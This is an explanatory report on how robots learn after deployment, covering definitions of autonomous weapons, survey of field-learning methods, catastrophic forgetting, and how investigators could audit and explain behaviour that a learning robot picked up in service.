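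A competence check could help Robot A on wet clay. When the robot first brakes there, it measures a friction of 0.3 instead of the predicted 0.7. The check could respond to a gap that large by slowing the robot or calling an operator until the estimate settles. It couldn't help with the first braking unless another sensor recognised the clay. Beyerer concedes that the robots of 2021 were still several research milestones away from robust self-assessment for complex tasks.

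### Definitions of autonomous weapons

Definitions matter more than scales if a treaty or ban will depend on them. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar description. Neither mentions learning, so both include a weapon whose learning has been frozen if it selects and attacks its own targets, and exclude an unarmed robot however much it learns.

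China proposed a much narrower definition at the UN weapons talks in 2018. One of its five characteristics was "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns by itself through interacting with its environment and extends its abilities beyond what people expect. This makes learning a yes-or-no condition. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, its maker can take it outside the definition by freezing its software, even if it still selects human targets and nobody can call it off. A state that had predicted a wide range of behaviour could also argue that nothing its weapon learned went beyond what people expected.

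In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue against defining autonomous weapons as a class. Engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and a function isn't necessarily objectionable because it is autonomous or uses AI, or acceptable because it isn't or doesn't. People object to anti-personnel mines, which contain no AI, but perhaps nobody would object to a robot that learns to recognise obstacles along its path. They propose instead a database of individual capabilities, listing each one's intended uses, programming techniques and known risks.

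This approach suits learning well, because a robot rarely learns in all its functions at once. A drone might keep learning how to fly in gusty wind while its target recognition stays frozen. A single learning grade for the whole drone would hide this distinction, which matters most to the people below it. But the proposed entry for programming techniques would also need to record whether a capability is still changing. "Neural network, reinforcement learning" could describe both Robot B and Robot C, because it records only how engineers produced the capability.

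### What a better scale would separate

A better scale could therefore be a short profile of each function that can change. Five questions would cover most of what existing scales mix together or omit.

| Question | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change? | One friction value | Nothing | The whole network |
| How fast? | At every braking | Never in use | At every round of retraining |
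| Within what bounds? | None set | Not applicable | None set |
| Who approves a change? | Nobody | The maker, if it issues a new version | Nobody |
| How hard is a change to explain? | Easy from the log | No changes in use to explain | Hard, and the work starts again after each round |

The existing scales already contain parts of this profile. The European roadmap has levels for what can change, Stumborg and colleagues ask who authorises the change, and the Zurich schema grades how hard it is to explain. Bounds get the least attention. The roadmap includes them on a separate ladder for configurability, which ranks a robot that switches among configurations preset by its designers below one that reconfigures itself in response to outside events. The adaptability ladders make no such distinction, so Robot A would stay at level 2 even if its designers confined the friction estimate to values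 between 0.1 and 0.8.

Bounds matter most when changes come too quickly for anyone to approve each one. Nobody can review every change in a motor controller that adapts within a second, but an engineer can approve the range of adaptation in advance. If a robot changes once a month, a person can examine each new version, so wide bounds are easier to accept. An assessor needs to read the second and third rows along with the fourth, because the answer "nobody" in the fourth could describe either a reasonable design or a reckless one.

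The profile's five questions may need a sixth, about whether a problem stays isolated or cascades through the system. This is one of the 13 dimensions that *UncerTax* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) uses to classify uncertainty in robots that adapt themselves, and it rates machine-learning components as a high-risk source of uncertainty whose effects cascade. An error in Robot A's friction value, for example, is much more serious if both the brakes and the route planner use it. But *UncerTax* assigns the uncertainty from machine-learning components to the design stage and lists frequent software updates separately, under development. A robot that retrains itself in service fits neither entry well, because its learning components create new uncertainty during operation.

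The profile would also make it easier to decide when a grade has expired. If Robot C's maker resumes training after an evaluation, the answers to the first two questions change that day. A buyer's contract could require a new evaluation after any such change. That rule would be hard to apply to a single MARA score, which might hardly change, or to Robot C's score for E, which would not change at all.

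## How do robots learn after deployment today?

Robots can learn after they leave the factory in several ways. The methods differ in what they change, how quickly they change it and what they leave for an inspector to examine. Relatively few work while the robot is doing its job. In a September 2026 survey of self-improving humanoids, Nguyen and colleagues list 32 entries in a table of representative methods. Eight update the robot online, twelve between episodes and twelve offline.

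### Trial and error on the robot itself

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves its score by trial and error. Researchers have done most of this training in simulators, where a robot can fall over a million times quickly and without damage. A real robot needs more time for each attempt and may break.

*DayDreamer* (2022) reported training four real robots without a simulator. The method uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. The robot acts with its current policy and records the results. The world model trains on these records, and the policy then trains on outcomes the world model predicts. The robot uses the improved policy to collect more records, and the cycle repeats. The world model generates many predicted steps for each real one, so the robot needs far fewer real attempts.

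One of the four robots, a quadruped called the A1, learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, without anyone resetting it by hand between attempts. When it was then pushed, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to roll over and stand up again after hard ones, according to Nguyen and colleagues. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats DayDreamer as an early example, and the field has advanced since 2022, but the A1's results still show that a test report can go out of date within ten minutes.

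Some later systems learned more reliably because a person helped. In HIL-SERL, another method in the survey, a robot arm starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and an operator corrects it during practice. The arms reached 100% success on a set of dexterous tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours, and by then they no longer needed corrections. Without the corrections, success was 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. An operator might be available in a repair shop, but not to a robot searching a collapsed tunnel. In a related experiment, Robot-Trains-Robot, a robot arm helped instead of a person, using force sensors to support a humanoid while it practised.

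### Small corrections to a frozen policy

Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, left the main policy alone and trained a second, much smaller network to correct it. They first trained a base policy to imitate human demonstrations and froze it. The robot then practised the task. At every step, the second network received the sensor readings and the base policy's proposed action, and added a correction:

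a = a_base + a_correction

The only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded. To learn from so little, the method also trains a "critic", a network that uses stored attempts to estimate how good each combined action is. The correction network then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. These estimates can be far too high for actions unlike any in the critic's data, so Ankile and colleagues rescaled the signals inside the critic to limit the error. They also drew half of every training batch from the original demonstrations.

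They used the method on a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands, which learned a two-handed package handover by physically practicing it. To their knowledge, nobody had successfully trained a humanoid with such hands by reinforcement learning in the real world before.

Engineers can limit the size of the correction, which keeps the robot close to its original behaviour while it explores. If the base policy moves a gripper 20 millimetres in one step and the limit is 2 millimetres, the gripper moves between 18 and 22 millimetres. But the limit applies to each step separately, so corrections can accumulate. At 20 steps a second, 2-millimetre corrections in the same direction would add up to 20 centimetres in five seconds, unless the base policy counteracted them.

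During practice, the method updates the critic more than once per step the robot takes, and the correction network somewhat less often. Their parameters therefore change almost continuously, although useful improvement takes longer. The base policy never changes, so removing the correction network restores the robot's original behavior.

### Rehearsing on a copy of the terrain

In *TTT-Parkour*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) moved the trial and error back into simulation, where they reproduced the exact obstacle the robot was about to cross. They call this test-time training. Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, had to cross raised wedges, stakes, boxes and narrow beams without touching the ground or using its hands.

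Someone records the obstacle with a camera that measures colour and depth, and software turns the recording into an accurately sized 3D model. These two steps take 2 minutes and 10 seconds in total. Then 4,096 simulated copies of the robot practise on the model, all running on a single desktop graphics card. This takes about eight minutes for most terrains and up to 37 minutes for the slowest. The engineers then load the resulting policy onto the real robot, and the policy doesn't change during the crossing.

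The robot attempted each of 13 real terrains five times. The original policy failed every attempt on most of the difficult obstacles. After the extra training, the robot succeeded in more than 60% of attempts on most of the complex terrains and in all five attempts on the boxes and on the wedges.

Five attempts are too few to measure reliability well, since a policy that succeeds 60% of the time would still get five out of five in about 8% of such tests. The simulator also overestimated success, which exceeded 99% on every terrain in simulation but was four out of five on several terrains with the real robot. Results also depended heavily on the quality of the terrain model. When Zhu and colleagues built it from an iPhone recording instead, success fell from five out of five to one on the wedges, and from four out of five to none on one set of stakes. A mistake in scale can make a simulated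 beam too narrow to stand on, so the policy can't learn to cross it.

Nguyen and colleagues count TTT-Parkour among their eight online methods and say that the humanoid captures the terrain. But Zhu and colleagues write that the terrain was captured manually and that the policy was not updated once it was on the robot. TTT-Parkour is therefore closer to very fast offline learning for one place. It could still produce a new policy for every obstacle on a route, and an inspector would have about ten minutes to examine each policy.

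### Changing the inputs instead of the parameters

Some robots, like the packing robot with its stored demonstration, adapt while all their learned parameters stay fixed. SplitAdapter, another method in the survey, helps a humanoid lift loads of unknown weight. It separately estimates the object's mass and how the robot's body is departing from its expected behaviour, then feeds both estimates into a frozen policy. With a 6-kilogram load, outside its training range, the robot completed 93.3% of its tasks, compared with 60% for a version that combined the two estimates.

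A person can also supply the new input. GentleHumanoid takes a safe force limit as one of its inputs, and its engineers trained it with limits from 5 newtons, gentle enough for holding a balloon, to 15 newtons, strong enough for helping someone to stand. A new limit takes effect immediately, and anyone can read its value. Neither method has to store anything lasting, so neither has to involve learning in the field.

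### Capsules written in the field

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that keeps what it learns. Six of the ten authors work at Skylark Labs, which has a product version of the system, and the others are at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. The authors intend the system for mines, disaster sites and battlefields, where a robot may have no connection to a data centre.

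Before the robot is deployed, an operator demonstrates each task once. Software cuts the demonstration into two to four skills and stores each one as a "capsule". A capsule contains a code for the situation, the path of the movement and the positions of reference points on the object. To pick up a shield, for example, the robot retrieves the closest matching capsule, then shifts and rotates the stored path to fit the shield's current position. It checks for collisions and unreachable positions before moving, then uses its sensors to check whether the movement worked.

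The robot writes a new capsule when the confidence of its frozen base policy has dropped below a threshold, the situation lies near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and the sensors confirm that every phase of the movement succeeded. Writing the capsule takes one pass through the network and one insertion into memory. No operator chooses or labels the event, and no parameters change. Later successes strengthen a capsule, while unused capsules fade and the system eventually deletes them. The system also merges nearly identical capsules.

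The robot can extend the kinds of skill it already has, but it cannot invent a new kind of task. It might learn to lift a heavier shield, for example, or to walk through dense weeds after learning on grass. Still, each new capsule becomes a starting point for the next, so after many small extensions the robot could be doing something quite far from the original demonstration. Singh and colleagues have not measured how the range of a skill grows with the number of capsules.

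They tested the system on an arm, a quadruped, a humanoid, a quadcopter and an off-road vehicle. They scored the initial capsules, let the robots write new ones while working through varied conditions, and scored them again.

| Measure | Before field learning | After field learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success on single skills | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on whole missions | 70.3% | 80.5% |
| Success on ordinary tasks, mean of the five machines | 65.8% | 68.0% |

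The first and last rows are hard to reconcile, because tasks are made of skills. If a task needed three skills and they failed independently, the improvement in the first row would raise the task's success rate from about 41% to 68%. Singh and colleagues warn readers not to multiply the three measures, because they use different units. How hard the single-skill test was is also unclear. They describe the single-skill result in one place as coming from the varied conditions the robots had been learning from, and in another as coming from separate held-out tests, which would be much stronger evidence.

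All five machines improved on ordinary tasks, by between 1.8 and 2.4 percentage points. Each of the quadcopter's scores is based on about 90 trials, so its 2.4-point gain amounts to roughly two more successes. A gain on every machine is encouraging, but it's hard to rule out luck without confidence intervals.

A standard frozen policy did far worse on the same missions, falling from 52.8% to 16.4% as the conditions varied. Field learning cannot explain the whole difference, since the standard policy started lower and had no capsules. A fairer comparison would use the same capsule system with writing switched off. Singh and colleagues report only a partial version of this comparison, for single skills, and say they did not run it machine by machine.

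They also acknowledge that the sensor check can be wrong, in which case the robot could store a bad capsule and reuse it. They have not yet established how often this happens or measured the writing process in field deployments. The paper therefore supports the claim that a robot can extend its skills without a person labelling its experience, but not that it can do so reliably in service.

### Retraining on pooled data

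QT-Opt, an early research example of central retraining, used several weeks of data from seven robots to train an arm to grasp varied objects, according to Ankile and colleagues.

Pooled data can also be generated without deployed robots. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which each policy helps to produce the training data for the next. One such system, DexFlywheel, starts from a single human demonstration. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstration, improves the policy by reinforcement learning, records the policy's attempts, varies the scenes and repeats the cycle. This produced more than 2,000 demonstrations for four dexterous tasks, and the resulting policies succeeded in 81.9% of held-out tests. A maker could run a similar cycle on logs from customers' robots, but DexFlywheel is not evidence that any maker does.

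Computing time is becoming less of a limit. Nguyen and colleagues cite a method that trains a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. With such a method, the time between releases would depend mostly on testing.

### When new learning damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is a risk for any robot that learns by changing its parameters, because different skills share them.

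A simplified version of Robot C, the arm that retrains its own network, shows how learning a new task can disrupt an old one. Suppose the arm sets its pushing force, in newtons, by the rule θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the connector and training adjusts θ₁ and θ₂. The old connector has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and θ₁ and θ₂ are both 5, so the arm pushes with the correct 10 newtons. A new connector has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and needs 8 newtons, but the arm pushes with only 5. Training on the new connector raises θ₁ to 8 and leaves θ₂ unchanged, because θ₂ has no effect on the force when x₂ = 0. The arm can now insert the new connector, but it pushes the old one with 13 newtons instead of 10.

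Training the arm on both connectors together could have produced θ₁ = 8 and θ₂ = 2, which suits both. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay, and is a standard remedy. It requires the robot to keep the old examples, and training a real network may not produce a setting that suits everything.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. They trained a general-purpose robot policy in five environments in turn and retested it on the earlier ones after each step. One version learned by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Because every task uses the same added parameters, learning a new task can still interfere with old skills.

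| After learning environment | Gain on the new environment (LoRA) | Change on earlier environments (LoRA) | Change on earlier environments (capsules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +16.8 points | – | – |
| 2 | +14.1 points | −4.7 points | −0.3 points |
| 3 | +11.3 points | −8.9 points | −0.5 points |
| 4 | +9.2 points | −13.6 points | −0.4 points |
| 5 | +7.8 points | −18.2 points | −0.6 points |

The LoRA version improved on every new environment, but its performance on about a third of the earlier tasks fell by more than five percentage points. A tester who looked only at the latest environment would have missed these losses. The capsules did much better because a new capsule does not overwrite an old one. But Singh and colleagues designed the capsule system and ran the comparison themselves, and they have not repeated it on real robots.

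Other methods reduce forgetting by storing skills separately. Nguyen and colleagues report that the LEGION system learned ten manipulation tasks with an average forgetting score of zero and an average success rate of 84%. SkillsCrafter, which gives each of 18 skills its own small set of added parameters, still forgot 16.0%, compared with 20.8% for the best comparable method.

Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring forgetting over a robot's life by subtracting each skill's present score from its best past score and averaging the differences. But an average can hide the loss that matters most. A robot that gets better at carrying boxes but forgets how to fall safely might still have a good score, and nobody may notice for months because it seldom falls. Some forgetting is also useful. After a technician replaces a worn gripper, the robot should stop compensating for the old one.

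### What each method leaves behind

Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no agreed way to audit a learned change after the fact. They consider changes easier to audit when stored outside the main network, as saved examples or small added modules. What an investigator would need depends on how the robot learns.

| Method | How fast behaviour can change | What the operator should keep |
|---|---|---|
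| Reinforcement learning on the robot | Ten minutes for the A1's response to pushes | Every version of the policy, with dates |
| Corrections to a frozen policy | Almost continuously during practice | One copy of the base policy and every version of the correction |
| Training on a copy of the terrain | About ten minutes for most terrains | The terrain model and the policy trained on it |
| Stored capsules | After one successful movement | A dated log of capsules written, merged and deleted |
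| Central retraining | At each release | Every release and the data behind it |

Ankile and colleagues' method already keeps some of these records, because it stores its practice attempts to learn from them repeatedly. An investigator would also need to know which version of the correction was running, as with Robot C.

Capsules are easier to inspect than network parameters because each one records a particular movement in a particular situation. But the system deletes and merges capsules to save space. If a robot had an accident in March and investigators opened its memory in June, the capsule responsible might be gone. The log in the table would solve this, but it would take up some of the space that deletion was meant to save.

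### What robots in service do

The experiments above were research trials, and they don't show that robots in commercial or military service learn the same way. Nguyen and colleagues write that most humanoid systems remain frozen after deployment, and that most existing robots discard much of the experience they collect. Singh and colleagues write that today's physical AI systems largely stop learning when training ends, and that improving the usual general-purpose policies requires central retraining.

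These statements agree, but neither group backs them with a count of robots in service, and both have a reason to stress how static existing robots are. Nguyen and colleagues are arguing for a new research field, and Singh and colleagues are presenting an alternative to frozen policies. The statements are also compatible with the existence of robots like Robot A, whose software an engineer could reasonably call frozen even though its friction value changes.

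Singh and colleagues divide existing autonomous defence systems into those that watch and report and those that carry out a single strike, and say that neither kind adapts to its surroundings. This broad description does not establish what any particular army's robots do, or how often their makers send them retrained software. It is consistent with ANYmal, the quadruped in the 2020 search-and-rescue trial, which did not learn during operation, although ANYmal was a prototype and not a weapon.

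The best general assumption is therefore that a robot in service has a frozen policy, but that assumption is a weak basis for buying one. A buyer can't learn from researchers' accounts of the field whether a given maker sends out retrained policies or how it tests them first, and would have to check the maker's update policy and test records. The buyer should also ask separately about small adjustable values such as friction, because the maker may not think of adjusting them as learning.

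The case for learning on board is strongest where updates cannot reach the robot. Singh and colleagues mention mine shafts, the deep ocean and the surface of Mars, where signals from Earth take 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. Mars is the weakest of these examples because, although the delay makes it impossible to steer a robot by hand, engineers on Earth could still retrain its policy, test the new version and send it overnight.

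## Why does behaviour learned in the field take so long to explain?

The Zurich schema's highest grade for learning refers to "great effort" and "a long period", which have partly different causes. The effort goes into analysing networks that are hard to interpret and repeating the analysis after every change. Much of the long period is spent waiting, for example for a rare behaviour to occur. Robot C, the workbench arm that retrains its own network on its attempts to insert connectors, has all of these problems.

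### Opaque even when nothing changes

If Robot C's engineers stopped all training, they could print out its ten million parameters and still not know why the arm tilts a connector to the left before it pushes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason. A network represents far more quantities than there are numbers in any one of its layers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity spreads over several numbers.

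Watching a robot may not reveal what it has learned, because different rules can produce the same movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot controlled by one of these models put a can of soup into a basket on command, but when the basket was five centimetres further to the left, it put the soup on the floor. With the basket in its original place, a robot that located the basket would have looked the same as one that repeated a memorised path.

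Grant and colleagues recorded a network's internal activity during one task, then inserted it while the robot was looking at a different scene and had a different instruction. The model π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, while two other models did so 52.1% and 57.0% of the time. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or the wrong block.

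The insertion overwrites late stages of the computation, so some replaying is likely however the policy normally works. But Grant and colleagues also cite tests by other researchers that support the conclusion that π0.5 relies on fixed positions. In those tests, moving the objects slightly cut its success rate to 38% or less. Grant and colleagues' own study took more than 420,000 trial runs on six models, none of which was learning at the time.

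### Explanations expire

Suppose Robot C's engineers take three weeks to find out that the arm tilts the connector because a shadow in the socket looks like a bent pin. By then Robot C has retrained many times, so their explanation describes a network that the arm no longer runs.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured how well old explanations fit retrained models that detect fraud in card payments. Each explanation listed the features that had made a payment look suspicious. To test a list, Ozechi replaced the values of its top five features with typical ones and checked how much the model's score changed, which should be a lot if the list is faithful. Explanations from the old model were still quite relevant to the retrained ones, but they were consistently less faithful than new explanations. The gap didn't widen over time.

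Small changes to a model may do less damage to earlier explanations of it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a measure of how much explanations shift between saved versions of a model, and reports that with some methods they often shift little in the last stage of training. Explanations of Robot C might be similarly stable after a month with the same connector, but not on the day a new connector arrives.

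Retraining can make explanations of even very simple models out of date. *ReasonX* (2026) simulates retraining by splitting an income dataset in two and fitting a decision tree, at most three questions deep, to each half. Some of the rules that explained the first tree's decisions did not fully hold for the second.

### The same experience in a different order

Two copies of Robot C can have the same experiences and end up behaving differently. The simplified arm from the example of forgetting shows how. Its pushing force is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both parameters at 5 to begin with, and it needs 10 newtons for the old connector (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1) and 8 for the new one (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0). After each connector, training makes the smallest change to the parameters that would have given the right force:

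θ ← θ + (required force − actual force) × x / (x₁² + x₂²)

| Order of training | Final θ₁ and θ₂ | Force on old connector | Force on new connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, then new | 8 and 5 | 13 N | 8 N |
| New, then old | 6.5 and 3.5 | 10 N | 6.5 N |

Each arm's settings suit the connector it met last but not the other one. An investigator who compared the arms' logs without regard to order would find no difference between them. If both arms kept alternating between the connectors, they would converge on θ₁ = 8 and θ₂ = 2, the only setting that suits both connectors. A network with ten million parameters usually has many settings that fit its data about equally well, so two real arms might never converge on the same one.

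*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that equally accurate models can work quite differently inside, and that explanations of how they handle the same input can contradict each other. The argument is about language models but doesn't depend on language. An engineer who has explained the tilt on one arm therefore has to check the explanation again on the next arm. Trial and error makes the differences between arms larger, since what an arm tries next depends on what it has already learned.

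### Lost conditions and rare behaviour

Some of the causes lie outside the robot. Suppose that for two weeks in September, low sun shone on Robot C's socket every afternoon and the connectors came from a batch with unusually stiff plastic. Robot C learned to push harder when the image was bright. Its log records bright images and high forces but no batch numbers, so an engineer can't tell from it why pushing harder worked. By November the sun has moved and the batch has run out, so the engineer can imitate the sunlight with a lamp but can't repeat the task with the same connectors.

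Other behaviour is so rare that nobody has a chance to study it. Suppose one version of Robot C would break a connector once in 5,000 insertions. If the arm makes 500 insertions in an eight-hour day and retrains every hour, each version makes about 60 insertions, so this version has a 99% chance of being replaced before it breaks anything. If later versions inherit the fault, it will take ten working days on average to appear. If the arm were frozen, engineers could collect observations of the same policy for as long as they liked.

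### Investigating an incident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident involving a volunteer in an exoskeleton. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their testimony with the robot's data to find out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

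The data came from an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of a flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for these devices, which store sensor readings, motor activity and control decisions. Robot C's investigators would also need a record of its learning.

Suppose that on its twentieth working day Robot C tilts a connector and cracks it, and a splinter injures a technician. The investigators first find out which version of the network was running. This is easy if the log records a version number for every action and the maker has kept a copy of each version. They then load that version and feed it the recorded images and readings. If it commands the tilt again, the fault was in the network rather than, for example, a loose gripper.

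Next, the investigators look for the data that caused the tilt. By the end of the twentieth day, Robot C has been through 160 versions. The investigators run a version from the middle of the series on the recorded images, then one from the middle of the half where the tilt must have started, and so on. If the tilt appeared once and stayed, about eight tests are enough to find the first version that has it. Suppose this is version 93, from the twelfth day. The relevant data are then those that turned version 92 into version 93.

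The investigators retrain version 92 on the same data, in the same order, with the same software and random numbers, to see whether they can reproduce the change. The result may still differ slightly because graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which affects the rounding, so it is worth repeating the training ten times. If nine of the ten networks tilt the connector, the data made the tilt likely. If only one does, the tilt was largely an accident of training, and looking for an experience that caused it may be a waste of time.

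The last step is to find out which experience caused the tilt. One way is to leave out a single trial, retrain the robot and see whether the tilt disappears. But by the twelfth day Robot C has stored about 5,800 trials, and if each retraining takes ten minutes, testing them all this way would take 40 days. It might also find nothing, because a robot can learn a habit from many similar trials, and removing any one of them then makes no difference.

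The table shows the estimated amount Robot C would have to store in a month for all of this, based on 22 eight-hour working days, hourly retraining, and the same network size as before.

| Question | What to store | Assumption | Volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version acted? | Every version of the network | 40 MB each | 7 GB |
| What data changed it? | Camera images as the network received them | 10 colour images a second, 128 × 128 pixels, uncompressed | 311 GB |
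| What data changed it? | Joint positions, forces and commands | 50 numbers, 500 times a second | 63 GB |
| Can the change be reproduced? | State of the training software, order of the data, random numbers | 81 MB per round | 14 GB |
| Which experience was responsible? | Video of the whole bench, with connector batch numbers | 5 megabits a second, compressed | 396 GB |

The total is about 790 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. The copies of the network take up less than 1% of that, so a maker would have little excuse for not keeping them. A mobile robot with several high-resolution cameras would need many times as much storage, and might have no connection for transferring the data.

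How long the recorder keeps its data could be a bigger problem than how much it stores. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), recorders overwrite all but the most recent data. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. The tilt was eight days old when the technician was injured, and even 25 hours would cover only the last three working days before the injury. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for research into what such a recorder should store, how often and over what period. A robot that learns in the field would need to keep the data behind a change for at least as long as the change affects its behaviour, which may be the rest of its service life. Christen and colleagues already ask evaluators to check a recorder's plan for long-term storage.

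### Copies, summaries and comparisons

One way to explain a network is to build a surrogate, a small readable model that imitates its choices. For Robot C this could be a decision tree with rules such as "if the socket looks dark and the force exceeds 6 newtons, tilt left." Engineers can fit a new tree after every round of retraining. But a surrogate explains the network only where the two agree, and a tree with a few questions can cover few of the rare cases that cause accidents. A maker who offers a surrogate should report how often it agrees with the network on trials not used to fit it.

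A policy summary shows people what the policy does in a few situations and leaves them to infer the rest. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that the best situations to show depend on how the viewer generalises from them. In simulations, a summary designed for one way of generalising gave worse results with another. In their study with people, viewers generalised differently in different contexts, and the results showed that matching the summary to the viewer can help. A summary that works for Robot C's engineers could therefore mislead the technicians who stand next to the robot.

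Explanations can also fail to improve understanding. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 non-experts understood a program that played a simple strategy game. One group saw maps of the program's attention, another saw bars showing the rewards it predicted, a third saw both, and a fourth got no explanation. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than the group with no explanation. If the groups were equal, each had 31 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit from the maps or the bars alone.

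People's opinions of an explanation don't reliably show how much it helped them, so their understanding has to be tested. In the user study from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant used two kinds of summary of how a team of software agents coordinated its tasks. Participants answered questions better with the new kind but showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings, possibly because the older kind looked like a familiar flowchart.

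For a robot that keeps learning, asking what changed since yesterday is often more useful than asking how the whole policy works. *I Don't Think So* (2021) presents an algorithm that runs two policies side by side, finds where they choose different actions, and shows people the most prominent conflicts. People did better with these summaries than with an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a way to collect such conflicts. The method runs the first policy until the second would choose a different action. It then runs each policy separately for a fixed number of steps, records where each ends up, and returns control to the first policy.

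With versions 92 and 93 of Robot C, the comparison might show the connector sliding in under one version and cracking under the other. This comparison would need a simulator, since a real arm can't return to the exact moment when the versions diverged. The engineers would also have to decide what counts as a conflict, because two versions of an arm will differ by a fraction of a millimetre at almost every step, and a list of every difference would be useless.

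Two versions may also behave alike for different reasons. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compares how strongly each version relies on each input and checks whether the shifts match changes in behaviour. If version 93 had begun to rely on image brightness, this kind of check could have revealed it before the arm cracked anything.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Leaving out one trial at a time is slow, so researchers estimate the effect instead. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing simulated demonstrations for robot training, sets out the standard method, the influence function. For a training example z and a measure of behaviour f, the influence is

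Ψ = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ₀)

where θ₀ is the trained parameters and ℓ is the training error on the example. The last factor describes how the example pulls on the parameters. H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold them in place, and the first factor describes how the behaviour responds when they move.

For example, suppose an arm learns a single parameter, its pushing force, by averaging the forces used in 100 successful trials. The average is 10 newtons, and one trial used 18. If the error is half the squared difference between the learned force and the force used in a trial, that trial's influence is 18 − 10 = 8. Removing it should then lower the learned force by 8/100, or 0.080 newtons. Recalculating the average without it gives a drop of 0.081. The estimate is almost exact and requires no retraining.

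The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that H has an inverse. Robot C's hourly rounds probably stop well short of a minimum, and a large network often has parameters that can change without affecting the error, in which case H has no inverse. Practical tools therefore use approximations.

*CUPID* (2025) uses one of these, called TRAK, to estimate how individual demonstrations affected a robot's performance. Training does not always give the same result, so TRAK can average its estimates over several networks trained from different random starting points. *CUPID* uses a single network to save computing time and notes that more would probably improve accuracy. Averaging would help a maker learn what such data tend to teach, but it could hide what they taught the particular arm an investigator is examining.

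### Looking inside robot foundation models

Since 2025, researchers have also tried to read the internal activity of robot foundation models, which are large networks trained for many tasks. Much of this work adapts methods developed for language models, but Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that findings about language models do not automatically apply to robot models.

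Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for parts of a network associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". They then turned these parts up while a simulated robot did each of ten tasks ten times per setting. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further with the "fast" parts turned up than with the "slow" ones, so the words had some connection with what the robot did.

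They also compared a model before and after further training on a particular kind of robot. Almost all of the largest changes were in how the network encoded movements, while its associations with ordinary words changed only modestly. An explanation based on the word "slow" might therefore still hold after retraining, but an explanation of a particular movement, such as Robot C's tilt, would be less likely to.

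Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of a few "features". If x is a list of activity values inside the policy, the autoencoder looks for directions uᵢ and strengths αᵢ such that

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

where b is a constant and nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. Its training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the total strength of the features. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing, such as "gripper near the bowl".

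In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features for types of movement and for meanings, but also features that reflected particular training episodes. They also found that training a model further on a small dataset increased this memorisation. Robot C learns from a small number of its own trials, so it too may store individual trials instead of a general rule.

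Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, according to Ahmed and colleagues, who think this share depends on how the autoencoder is built. Ahmed and colleagues named a feature only if it was active almost exclusively when a recorded fact was true, and kept the name only if it still fitted on new episodes. Many features passed both tests. Their system, MIND, monitors the named features while the robot works, raises an alarm when they depart from the pattern of successful runs, and has a language model write a short diagnosis.

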